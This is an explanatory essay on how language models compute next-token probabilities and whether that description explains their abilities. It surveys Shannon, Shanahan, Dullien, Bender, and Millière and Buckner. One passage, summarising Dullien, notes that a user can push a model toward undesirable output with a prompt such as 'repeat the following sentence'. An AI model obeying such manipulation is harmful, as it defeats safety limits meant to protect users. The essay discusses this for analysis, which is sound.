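# Do conditional probabilities explain what language models can do, and why are their vector computations hard to put in human terms?

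## How a language model turns text into a probability for the next token

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compute this function with a neural network, a long series of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. Training on enormous amounts of text sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what these operations compute. To write a poem, a proof or a working program, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the result.

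The probability of a token given the text before it is a conditional probability. On the conditional-probability view, which some researchers hold, a language model is simply a device that computes these probabilities and samples from them, and this description is adequate. Critics answer that it describes only a training task or an output format and doesn't explain the model's capabilities. Both sides mostly agree on how the model computes the probabilities.

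### From a sentence to a list of scores

To continue the unfinished sentence "The cat is walking in the", the software first splits it into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give a small example. In the string abcababc the most common pair is ab, so ab becomes a new symbol d and the string shrinks to dcddc. Then dc is the most common pair, so it becomes e and the string shrinks to ede. After many thousands of merges on real text, most common words are single tokens and rare words are split into several. The sentence about the cat can be treated as six tokens, one for each word.

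A learned table assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers (several thousand of them in a large model). None of these numbers has a label such as "animal" or "plural". They start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model's parameters. Vectors are useful because they can lie close together or far apart, and a network can treat close ones alike. Token ID numbers don't capture similarity in this way, since token 4,071 is no more like token 4,072 than like any other. According to Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, tokens that appear in similar linguistic contexts do roughly end up with nearby vectors. But Baptista and colleagues caution that nothing in training guarantees this even for synonyms, which may not consist of the same number of tokens.

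The six vectors then enter a transformer, the network design that dominates current language models. It keeps one running vector for each token position and sends them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the idea of this running vector as a "residual stream". Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at one position as a plain sum:

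new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

(Designs differ over where they rescale the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. Some do it after each addition, others inside the corrections.)

Attention moves information between positions. At the final "the", the layer multiplies the running vector by a learned matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one vector into another, to get a "query". It multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by a different matrix to get a "key" for each. For each position, the layer multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the products to get a single number. It then converts these numbers into weights that sum to 1. It averages the vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the running vector at the final "the". If "cat" has a large weight, the vector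 at "the" now contains information from "cat", which later layers can combine with other information at that position. Later tokens get no weight, so each position depends only on the text up to that point. The order of the vectors doesn't affect their weighted average, so the model needs a separate signal for word order. Designers supply one by adding a position-dependent vector to each embedding, or by adjusting the product of query and key according to how far apart the two tokens are.

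The feed-forward step processes each position separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a simple rule to each resulting number (replacing negatives with zero, for instance), multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the running vector. Without the rule, the two multiplications would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the running vector at the final position into a list of scores, called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary.

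### From scores to text

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary had only three tokens and the scores came out as 3 for "bedroom", 2 for "garden" and 0 for "sky". Scores are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function repairs this by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

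probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here s is a score and τ is the temperature, which the user or developer chooses. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the middle column below.

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
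| garden | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| sky | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponentials are taken, which widens the gaps between the scores and concentrates the probability on the most likely token. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly. No finite score gives a probability of exactly zero, so "sky" always has some probability.

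A few lines of code outside the network then draw the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities. The network itself only computes those probabilities, and for fixed parameters and a fixed text it computes the same ones every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Keeling and Street illustrate the process with the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?". The first draw may return "David". The software appends it, the network runs on the longer text, and the next draw may return "Fincher". This repeats until a draw returns a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

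Instead of drawing the next token at random, one can always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. This does not necessarily produce the most probable sentence. Suppose "bedroom" has probability 0.71 and "garden" has 0.26, but the most probable token after "bedroom" has probability 0.2, while the most probable token after "garden" has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "bedroom" and produces a pair of tokens with probability 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.14. The best pair that starts with "garden" has probability 0.26 × 0.9, or about 0.23. Checking every possible continuation would find the most probable one, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, which makes this impractical.

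### Whole strings and the training loss

That multiplication is an instance of the chain rule of probability. For any string of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the opening of a text, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "is" 0.2 after "The cat", then the string "The cat is" has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001. The rule is an identity, true of any probability distribution over strings whatever, and so it is not by itself a hypothesis about language. Products like this become tiny very quickly. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each already come to about 0.000014, which is why software works with logarithms and adds instead of multiplying.

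Training uses the same logarithms. The algorithm takes a real text and looks up, at every position, the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms:

loss = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

With the scores above, the loss at that position is 0.35 if the real text continued with "bedroom", 1.35 if it was "garden" and 3.35 if it was "sky". For "The cat is" the three losses are 3.00, 4.61 and 1.61, and their sum, 9.21, is the negative logarithm of 0.0001. Lowering the token-by-token loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of whole training texts. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss, adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction, and moves on to more text. Meta trained its Llama 3 family of models on about 15 trillion tokens. Nobody writes in rules about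 grammar or about subjects such as cats at any stage. The result is a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text.

The lowest expected loss a model can reach is above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Baptista and colleagues show that if the network is flexible enough to represent the true conditional probabilities of the source, those probabilities minimise the expected loss. They define the "true" distribution by all the text that exists on Earth, and they acknowledge that real training sets are a filtered and rebalanced part of it.

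### Why the probabilities cannot come from a table of counts

The idea began with counting, the obvious way to obtain a conditional probability. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted samples of text with the same statistics as English. For letter pairs, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter appeared, and wrote down the letter after it. He then repeated the process with the new letter. This procedure draws each letter with the right conditional frequency without anyone having to compile a table. Conditioning on two preceding letters gave near-words such as "demonstures", and conditioning each word on the one before gave the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Statisticians call these n-gram models, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the previous n − 1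 symbols. Shannon stopped at word pairs because he considered the labour of going further "enormous".

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how much predictability short n-grams miss by testing human readers, who know the statistics of their language implicitly. One reader guessed a passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 right on the first try. In a larger test, the reader's first guess was right 36 times in 100 given the two preceding letters and 80 times in 100 given a hundred. Shannon also measured uncertainty in bits per letter, which is the training loss calculated per letter with base-2 logarithms. The uncertainty is 4.7 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely, about 3.3 bits given the two preceding letters, and roughly 1 bit given a hundred letters of context. Much of what makes English predictable therefore depends on more context than short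 n-grams include.

Counting how often each token follows a given context in the training data cannot supply these probabilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, contexts of ten tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contain at most 15 trillion stretches of that length, so a table of counts would have data for no more than one context in 6 × 10³³. This figure overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those contexts are gibberish that no one will ever type, but counting also fails for sensible text. A new sentence of any considerable length probably matches nothing in the training data word for word, and models condition on thousands of tokens, not ten. A context that never occurred has no frequency to look up, and if a context occurred only once, whatever followed it has an observed frequency of 100 per cent, which is no more useful as an estimate.

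The older remedy for contexts missing from the training text was to use shorter ones that did occur. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) describe this as gluing together short overlapping pieces of the training text, and point out that it misses similarities between sentences. A good model that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also find "A dog was running in a room" fairly likely, though the two share almost no words. Their solution, also used in transformers, was to give every word a learned vector (of between 30 and 100 numbers in their experiments) and compute the probability as a smooth function of these vectors. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, swapping one for the other changes the probability only slightly, so one training sentence raises the probability of many similar sentences. The number of parameters grows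 linearly with vocabulary size and context length, whereas a full table of probabilities grows exponentially with context length. On two collections of text, their network beat the best n-gram models of the day.

A modern network may well reproduce the frequencies of short, common phrases. For almost everything else, it calculates a probability for text that has no count. The claim that a language model "stores word statistics" is false if it means that the model stores a table of counts. It may be true in some looser sense, but anyone making the claim would still have to specify which calculation the model performs.

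### Objective, function and mechanism

Developers usually train the base model further, in a stage called post-training. This usually begins with fine-tuning, which keeps the same loss but uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning changes the loss. The model generates whole answers, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a separate model fitted to people's preferences, or from an automatic check on, say, the answer to a sum. A common version also penalises the new model for drifting from the old one. Baptista and colleagues write its loss as the negative of the average reward plus β times the divergence between the two models' distributions, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The model still outputs a probability for every token, but the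 reward has now shaped those probabilities as well as the corpus.

A question like "why did the model write that?" can be answered in terms of the objective, the function or the mechanism. The objective is what training made the model do well. The function is the mapping from input text to output probabilities that the model ended up with, and the mechanism is the internal steps that compute this mapping. For example, suppose the objective is to get a thousand sample sums of two-digit numbers right. Many functions meet it, including correct addition and any function that is right on the samples but wrong elsewhere. Even if the function is correct addition, the mechanism might be a table of every possible pair, or it might be adding column by column and carrying the one. Testing the model on two-digit sums can't show which mechanism it uses, because both give the same answers.

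The same gaps exist in language models. Keeling and Street define a language model as a function and the network as something that instantiates it, with each setting of the parameters corresponding to a particular algorithm for computing the probabilities. Many algorithms fit the training data, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats which one training selects as an open mathematical question. Levine also observes that two systems with identical behaviour can differ in how well people can understand their insides. "It predicts the next token" describes a base model's objective and the format of its function, but not its mechanism.

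Much of the dispute is about which of these an explanation has to mention, and they are easy to confuse. Baptista and colleagues gave a puzzle to a small model, Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters. A man drives from New York to Philadelphia between nine and noon on Monday, and back by the same route at the same hours on Tuesday. Must there be a place that he passes at the same time on both days? The model correctly answered yes. The three mathematicians still hold that any appearance of logical reasoning is mistaken, because the system rests entirely on next-token probabilities and has no logical constraints on its output. Keeling and Street describe training in almost the same way, but they list logical reasoning among the capabilities that models acquire by learning to predict text.

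Neither conclusion follows from the description alone. We can know that a system outputs a probability distribution without knowing what steps produced it, and those steps might or might not include something that could be called inference. Baptista and colleagues have separate evidence about their small model. When they asked for its reasoning, it wrote an argument with mistakes, such as putting the man in the same place at the end of both trips. Keeling and Street show that reasoning problems can take the form of prediction problems, but this does not explain how a given network solves them.

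Researchers study activations, the vectors of numbers that a network holds at a particular layer and token position for a given input. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In an intervention, researchers change an activation during a run to test whether the output also changes. The main kinds are ablation, which removes something, patching, which copies in an activation from another run, and steering, which adds a chosen vector. Levine says steering is often brittle and unreliable.

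A result from Lombardo and colleagues shows why both probes and interventions are needed. For each layer of two models with 32 billion parameters, they trained a linear correction, which is closely related to a probe, to predict the model's final output from the running vector at that layer. After the first layer, the correction's top-ranked token, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000, matched the model's final top-ranked token at about a fifth of positions. The model's own final matrix, applied directly to the same vectors, recovered almost nothing. The early vectors therefore contain information about the final output, but in a form that the final matrix cannot decode. Some of this information may be no more than Shannon's word pairs, since "States" is a fair guess after "United". Only an intervention can show whether the later layers build on this early information or work out the output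 afresh.

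## The case for describing language models as samplers and no more

People who hold the conditional-probability view can still accept that a network has internal steps. The usual argument for the view is that people forget what a language model computes, start to credit it with beliefs, values and intentions, and then misjudge what it will do. Shanahan makes this argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) by restating the questions people ask a model.

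### What a question to a model asks

Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast public body of human text. The same is true when the model completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", or "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". A reader takes the three answers as a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model is predicting likely words each time.

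Shanahan also compares a friend who tells you that Burundi is south of Rwanda with a simple question-answering program that gives the same answer. The friend can look at a map, argue with you or admit to a mistake. The program's model has only a probability for "Burundi" after certain words. Perhaps one could say that the model "knows" which words tend to follow which, but in Shanahan's view this is not knowledge of where Burundi is. For example, one can know that "little" follows "twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle, twinkle, little" states no fact. He doesn't object to saying that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, because people say this of encyclopedias without supposing that an encyclopedia believes anything.

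Shanahan treats next-token prediction as an engineering fact and finds it remarkable that it suffices for so many tasks that demand intelligence in humans, including reasoning problems absent from the training text. His explanation is that human writing contains many problems followed by correct solutions, so the likely continuation of a problem is an attempt to solve it, and sometimes a correct one. Models can also complete patterns in new material. After "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck". Shanahan says that a program that only cut and pasted fragments of its training text couldn't do this.

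He considers the objection that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge" and "belief". He can't rule out elaborate mechanisms, since neural networks can approximate any computable function. But he answers that having beliefs requires some way to check one's words against the world, and a bare model has none, whatever goes on inside it. This is a decent argument about belief, but as he acknowledges, it doesn't extend to reasoning. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can see that this follows without checking the world.

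### When "believes" starts to fit

The argument applies to the model alone, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan allows that "belief" becomes less misleading as that system gains abilities. A chatbot at least behaves in some way. A system that consults outside sources could correct a claim using what it finds, and a robot with a camera could check whether a pot is full of water. He still advises caution with all of these systems, partly because they did not learn language as people do, by living among other speakers.

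In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects some readers' interpretation of his earlier paper as saying that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He says his concern is with how people should use words, in the spirit of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and he takes no position on what models ultimately are. He had written that many tasks "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, but would now write "cast as", which leaves open whether the system that does them is intelligent. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

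The best-known argument for this view comes from someone who doesn't hold it in its strict form. Today's assistants can search the web, run code and take images as input, so they rank well above the bare model on his scale.

### Text as a path, safety as a probability

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, goes further in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL. He treats each token's vector as a point in a high-dimensional space, so a text is a path through that space. He compares the path to the snake in the video game Snake, because each new token extends it at the front and, once it reaches the model's maximum input length, its tail drops off. If the random numbers used to draw tokens are fixed in advance, the procedure is a function from paths to paths. Dullien thinks that words such as "ethics", "values" and "consciousness"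 do not apply to a function.

On this picture, developers train the function to mimic human text and then nudge it away from paths they don't want. Safety, or alignment, means being able to state and limit the probability of an undesirable path:

P(undesirable output | prompt) = Σ P(s | prompt)

where the sum runs over every undesirable sequence s. Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate each term by the chain rule. If the sum came to one in a million for typical prompts, a service that answered ten million of them a day should expect about ten undesirable answers daily. This is a far more definite statement than "the model has good values", and a test could prove it wrong.

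Dullien admits that nobody can currently add up the probabilities of all undesirable sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of a hundred tokens, and people can describe the undesirable ones only by example. Sampling avoids the need to go through every sequence. If three million independent samples contain no undesirable output, the rate is below one in a million with about 95 per cent confidence. But someone still has to judge the samples, and the result holds only for prompts like those in the test. Dullien notes that for any undesirable sequence shorter than the maximum length, one can choose a context that makes it as probable as possible. The instruction "repeat the following sentence", followed by the sentence, is often enough. A low average rate therefore offers little protection against a user who searches for a prompt that produces undesirable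 output.

Another problem is that whether a sequence is undesirable depends on where it is used. The same command to delete a folder is harmless in a scratch directory and disastrous on a hospital's server. Dullien partly acknowledges this when he defines undesirable sequences by what results when people or computers interpret them. Bounding the probability of harm would then require modeling both the language model and the setting in which its output is used.

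### The weather simulation and the human speaker

Dullien compares asking whether a language model might "wake up" to asking a meteorologist whether a weather simulation might. Both programs repeatedly compute a next step from what came before, and both stop when nobody runs them. The comparison is a fair objection to inferring a mind from the size of the calculation.

The comparison with weather simulation gives much less support to the idea that there is nothing to say about a language model beyond its probabilities. Meteorologists explain a forecast of rain by saying that an area of low pressure in the simulation moved east, not by listing multiplications. They are right, because the program holds numbers for the pressure at each place, and changing those numbers changes the forecast. Programmers chose and labelled those numbers, but nobody labelled the vectors in a language model, so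 it takes experiments to find out whether similar explanations are true of it. The outputs also differ, since simulated rain doesn't wet the ground, while code from a language model is real code that a machine can run. Dullien accepts this last point, and says that "literally anything can happen" when a random sequence generator is connected to your computer's command line.

A critic had objected that a brain is "just some proteins and currents", so he needs a further reason why the same argument doesn't apply to people. One reason he gives is that he "cannot begin putting a probability" on whether a given person will produce a given sequence of words. This is too strong. As a commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* pointed out, a person is far more likely to complain about lack of sleep than to recite a string of unrelated words, and a large body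 of text would give a decent estimate of how much more likely. Shannon's readers made such predictions one letter at a time, as language models do with tokens.

A model's probabilities are still exact by construction, while any figure for a person is an outside estimate. But this is a difference in what observers can calculate. If neuroscientists could compute the exact probability of my next word, I would not have fewer beliefs. Dullien's other reasons seem better to me. Humans have hormones, constantly monitor their energy levels and descend from millions of years of survivors. These facts plausibly matter to whether something can feel fear or want to live, but it is less clear why they should matter to whether it can reason. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke accepts that models are mappings between sequences and that brains are much harder to predict, but still defends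 describing models in human terms.

### The stochastic parrot is a claim about meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities and without any reference to meaning. This differs from "next-token predictor", though people often treat the two terms as the same. Someone can accept that a model outputs next-token probabilities and still think it calculates them from something that deserves to be called meaning, or deny meaning to a program that doesn't predict next tokens, such as one that fills in a whole page at once. If taken literally, "stitching together" is also a claim about mechanism, which Shanahan rejects because he says cutting and pasting could not solve unseen problems.

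Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, still defends the claim about meaning. In El País's interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she describes languages as systems of signs that have both form and meaning, and says that models manipulate only the form. Readers supply the meaning, because they automatically ask what an author meant by those words. She adds in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that companies deliberately encourage the illusion of an author by designing programs that write "I" and show the moving dots of a person typing.

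If readers attribute a mind to fluent text by reflex, their impression of a mind is poor evidence that there is one. I think Bender is right about this, and it would hold whatever experiments found inside the networks. But the impression is equally poor evidence against a mind, so her claim that models manipulate only form needs separate support. Training on text alone doesn't provide it, because the training objective doesn't determine which mechanism the network learns.

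Margaret Mitchell, another of the 2021 authors, now separates language models from "AI systems", which she says are not stochastic parrots. She defends the phrase as a way to stop people humanising AI. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* reports her defence and agrees that humanising AI is a problem, but disputes that this was the phrase's original purpose. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, extends the metaphor to agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. He accepts that agents can rewrite code until it works, and calls them flocks of parrots whose outputs interact. His main concern is that nobody can hold such a system accountable, which could be true whether or not it processes meaning.

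### The case against borrowed words

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, revive a warning from 1976 by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed that it implements understanding, which he ought to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Bender and Inie apply this warning to the terms "reasoning", "recognise" and "chain of thought". They also object to sentences that present the software as the one acting, because these hide the people who built it and use it.

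Bender and Inie's replacements vary in quality. Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* (2026) lists "automatic transcription" for "speech recognition", which loses nothing, and "undesirable output" for "hallucination", which Bender and Inie consider imperfect. "Undesirable output" is too broad because it also covers insults, while "hallucination" refers to false statements that look like true ones. "Fabricated statement" would be just as specific without suggesting that the software perceives anything.

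Describing language models in human terms can also narrow research. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common this habit is in paper abstracts. For each mention of a system, network or model, they used a small language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" in that place with the probability of "it". In computational linguistics, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" was more probable rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. For recent papers on large language models, they report a rise from over 40 per cent to 48 per cent in two years, but the scale of their chart ends at 30 per cent, so I trust the direction more than the level.

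Ibrahim and Cheng identify five assumptions behind the wording: that human-like methods are best for training models, that safe models must reason about human values, that tests made for people measure models well, that human-like behaviour reflects human-like intentions, and that using a model resembles talking to a person. They grant that such thinking has been productive, but want researchers to pursue alternatives alongside it. For example, instead of having a model write out its reasoning in words before it answers, Hao and colleagues fed the network's final vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. Someone who thinks of reasoning as talking to oneself might not think to try this.

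The example also shows that a researcher can avoid psychological words such as "thinks" without adopting the conditional-probability view. The system samples no tokens during those intermediate steps, so a description in terms of token probabilities would leave the steps out. The researcher can still describe them by saying what the vectors do.

### What "no more" would require

This view allows exact statements, avoids terms borrowed from human psychology and defines safety in a way that one can at least try to measure. To justify the words "and no more", its supporters must also show that a description in terms of probabilities omits nothing that would help explain the output. Shanahan doesn't claim this. DeLong (2025), an economist, comes closer in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co.*, where he calls trained networks extremely flexible interpolation functions, too simple for words like "reasoning"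 and "planning" even as metaphors. But interpolating means filling in values between known ones, and there are infinitely many ways to do that. DeLong himself says the "Deep Magic" of language models lies in how they interpolate, and that he wants to know why they behave as they do.

Dullien's function leaves the same thing open. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) argues on philosophical grounds for going beyond the next-token description. There is also a practical reason to do so. A complete list of a model's probabilities for every prompt would contain everything it could write, but nobody can compile one. Predicting what a model will do with an untried prompt, without running it, therefore requires other knowledge, such as what the training objective favours (which does help to predict some errors) or how the network computes its answers.

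Shanahan argues that we can trust a theorem prover because its computational steps mirror valid inferences. Before we could fully trust a language model's arguments, someone would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism that does the same. That discovery would change how much we should rely on the model and whether we should say that it reasons, even though its output probabilities would be unchanged.

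## The case that next-token prediction is the wrong level of explanation

A pocket calculator shows 12 after someone types 7 + 5. An engineer could explain this by listing the transistors that switched, and a programmer by saying that the chip adds binary numbers. Both are true, but only the programmer's explanation lets anyone predict the answer to 8 + 6 without tracing the transistors. Philosophers call these different levels of explanation.

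Many critics of the conditional-probability view accept that language models compute next-token probabilities, but they argue that this is the wrong level for explaining what the models can do. Some of their arguments are much better than others.

### What developers optimised the model for

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why anyone who reduces a language model to a "next-token predictor" stops there. The network only multiplies and adds, so one could just as well call it a number cruncher. Nobody does, and they think this is because developers adjusted all those numbers for the sake of predicting tokens. But developers then went on adjusting them for other ends:

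- Premise 1: What a thing is depends on what people designed and refined it to do.
- Premise 2: After the base model, developers refine language models to answer questions, give advice and keep an agreeable tone.
- Conclusion: The refined model is a question answerer and an adviser, and not only a next-token predictor.

The three philosophers support the first premise with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children began playing with it, and the manufacturer turned it into a toy by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 began as a liquid for displacing water from machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have reworked the basic formula for that use, so the philosophers say it is still "just a water displacer". They think language models are like Play-Doh because they too have been reworked for a new use.

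But a product's history shows what its makers are responsible for, not what it can do, and the dispute about language models is largely about what they can do. WD-40 stops a hinge from squeaking whatever its makers intended. The first premise can also be extended further than its defenders want. Companies refine their models to earn money, so a chatbot is a revenue machine in the same sense that it is an adviser, but calling it one explains none of its answers.

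Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also think the label matters a good deal. If language models only predicted tokens, they write, it would be hard to see how these systems could threaten humanity. This doesn't follow, because a system that only generates sequences could still do harm if someone connected it to a command line, as Dullien warns.

### Baseball, baking and genes

The same three philosophers have a better argument about explanation. Imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor instructions for whisking an egg. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why their abilities differ.

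A defender of the conditional-probability view can explain the difference between the two models by saying that one was trained on text about baseball and the other on text about baking. This is a good explanation and consistent with the view, but it doesn't account for finer differences. Suppose the baseball model is right about one obscure pitcher and wrong about another whom the training text mentions just as often. Explaining this requires knowing what the network learned from the text and how it uses what it learned.

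Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the token-level view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. But some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves even though this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand such cases, biologists have to follow selection among whole genomes as well as among genes. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment and so affect which copies survive. In the analogy, tokens are like replicators, and whole sentences and paragraphs are like interactors. Describing an essay as assembled token by token leaves out how its parts fit together, and the model must have learned something about this to assemble the essay well.

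Parts of the analogy are loose. Tokens in an answer don't compete for copies over generations, as genes do. The three philosophers claim a formal link, because in simple reinforcement learning a successful response gains weight just as a successful type gains a larger share of a population. But training a base model raises the probability of the token that actually came next, rather than trying out tokens and rewarding the successful ones. They also point to attention as a sign of higher-level structure, since it draws on many earlier tokens and not only the last. The conditional-probability view already allows for this, because it conditions on the whole preceding text. Still, their main point, that one can know how a thing gets put together without knowing how it is organised, doesn't depend on the formal link or on attention.

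### Hammers striking strings

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a language model can't have some cognitive capacity because it performs statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. These descriptions are correct, but the inference needs another premise, that no system fitting the description could have the capacity. Without that premise, the same reasoning would show that pianos can't produce harmony because they are sets of hammers that strike strings, and that brains can't think because they are collections of firing neurons.

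It is easy to mistake a description of how a language model works for evidence of what it can't do. *In defense of stochastic parrots* describes a language model's workings as "math, not magic". That is true, but it doesn't rule out any ability, since the programs that prove theorems are mathematics too. Shanahan's argument about belief avoids this mistake by adding the premise that a believer must be able to check its words against the world.

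*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a mathematical result that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. So anyone who wants to rule out a capacity such as arithmetic or chess because the system "only predicts tokens" would have to show that it can't be calculated efficiently, which seems hopeless. Consciousness is a harder case, since people disagree about whether it is a calculation at all. The result also shows only that some predictor could approximate each of these functions, not which ones a particular network learned from its training text.

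Exposing the fallacy is therefore no evidence that a model has the capacity in question. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything a questioner might type. It would talk like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent. If the programmers attached a probability to each stored reply, Blockhead would output conditional probabilities too. The phrase "computes next-token probabilities" therefore fits both a machine that looks answers up and one that works them out, so we can't use it to determine which of the two a language model resembles.

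No one could build a complete Blockhead, for the same reason that no one could build a complete table of counts, but partial versions are a real possibility. Researchers have trained neural networks on randomly labelled data, which had no rule to find, and the networks memorised the labels of millions of items. Millière and Buckner suggest treating memorisation as the default hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. In the second part of their introduction, they argue that this evidence must include interventions inside the network. They say that one could write out the whole network as a single enormous formula, but that the formula would be useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a given situation.

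Defenders of the conditional-probability view can reply that the comparison with brains assumes what is in dispute. We already know that people think, so nobody takes "it's just neurons" as evidence to the contrary, but we have no such prior knowledge about language models. The reply is correct, so the comparison gives no reason to credit a model with thought. But Millière and Buckner only have to show that a form of argument is bad, and one counterexample is enough for that.

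### The objective and the thought

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper attacks the claim that chatbots merely guess the next word. She calls it "highbrow misinformation", meaning a claim that is rarely literally false but misleads readers. To show what a pure text predictor does, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. Current chatbots answer the question because developers train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Piper concludes that nearly all of their intelligent behaviour comes from this further training.

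The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as Piper partly admits, so she is comparing a weak model without the later training to strong models with it. Larger base models do better than she suggests. When the prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, a larger base model will often continue with a decent translation. One of Piper's readers objected that later training only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right that the output is still a probability for every token, but this doesn't settle how much the shift matters.

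Piper also points out that chatbots can write deliberately surprising text on request, and asks how a machine that produced only likely tokens could do that. This argument fails because the model conditions on the request, and a bizarre sentence is quite probable after a request for one, even though it would be improbable in an ordinary conversation.

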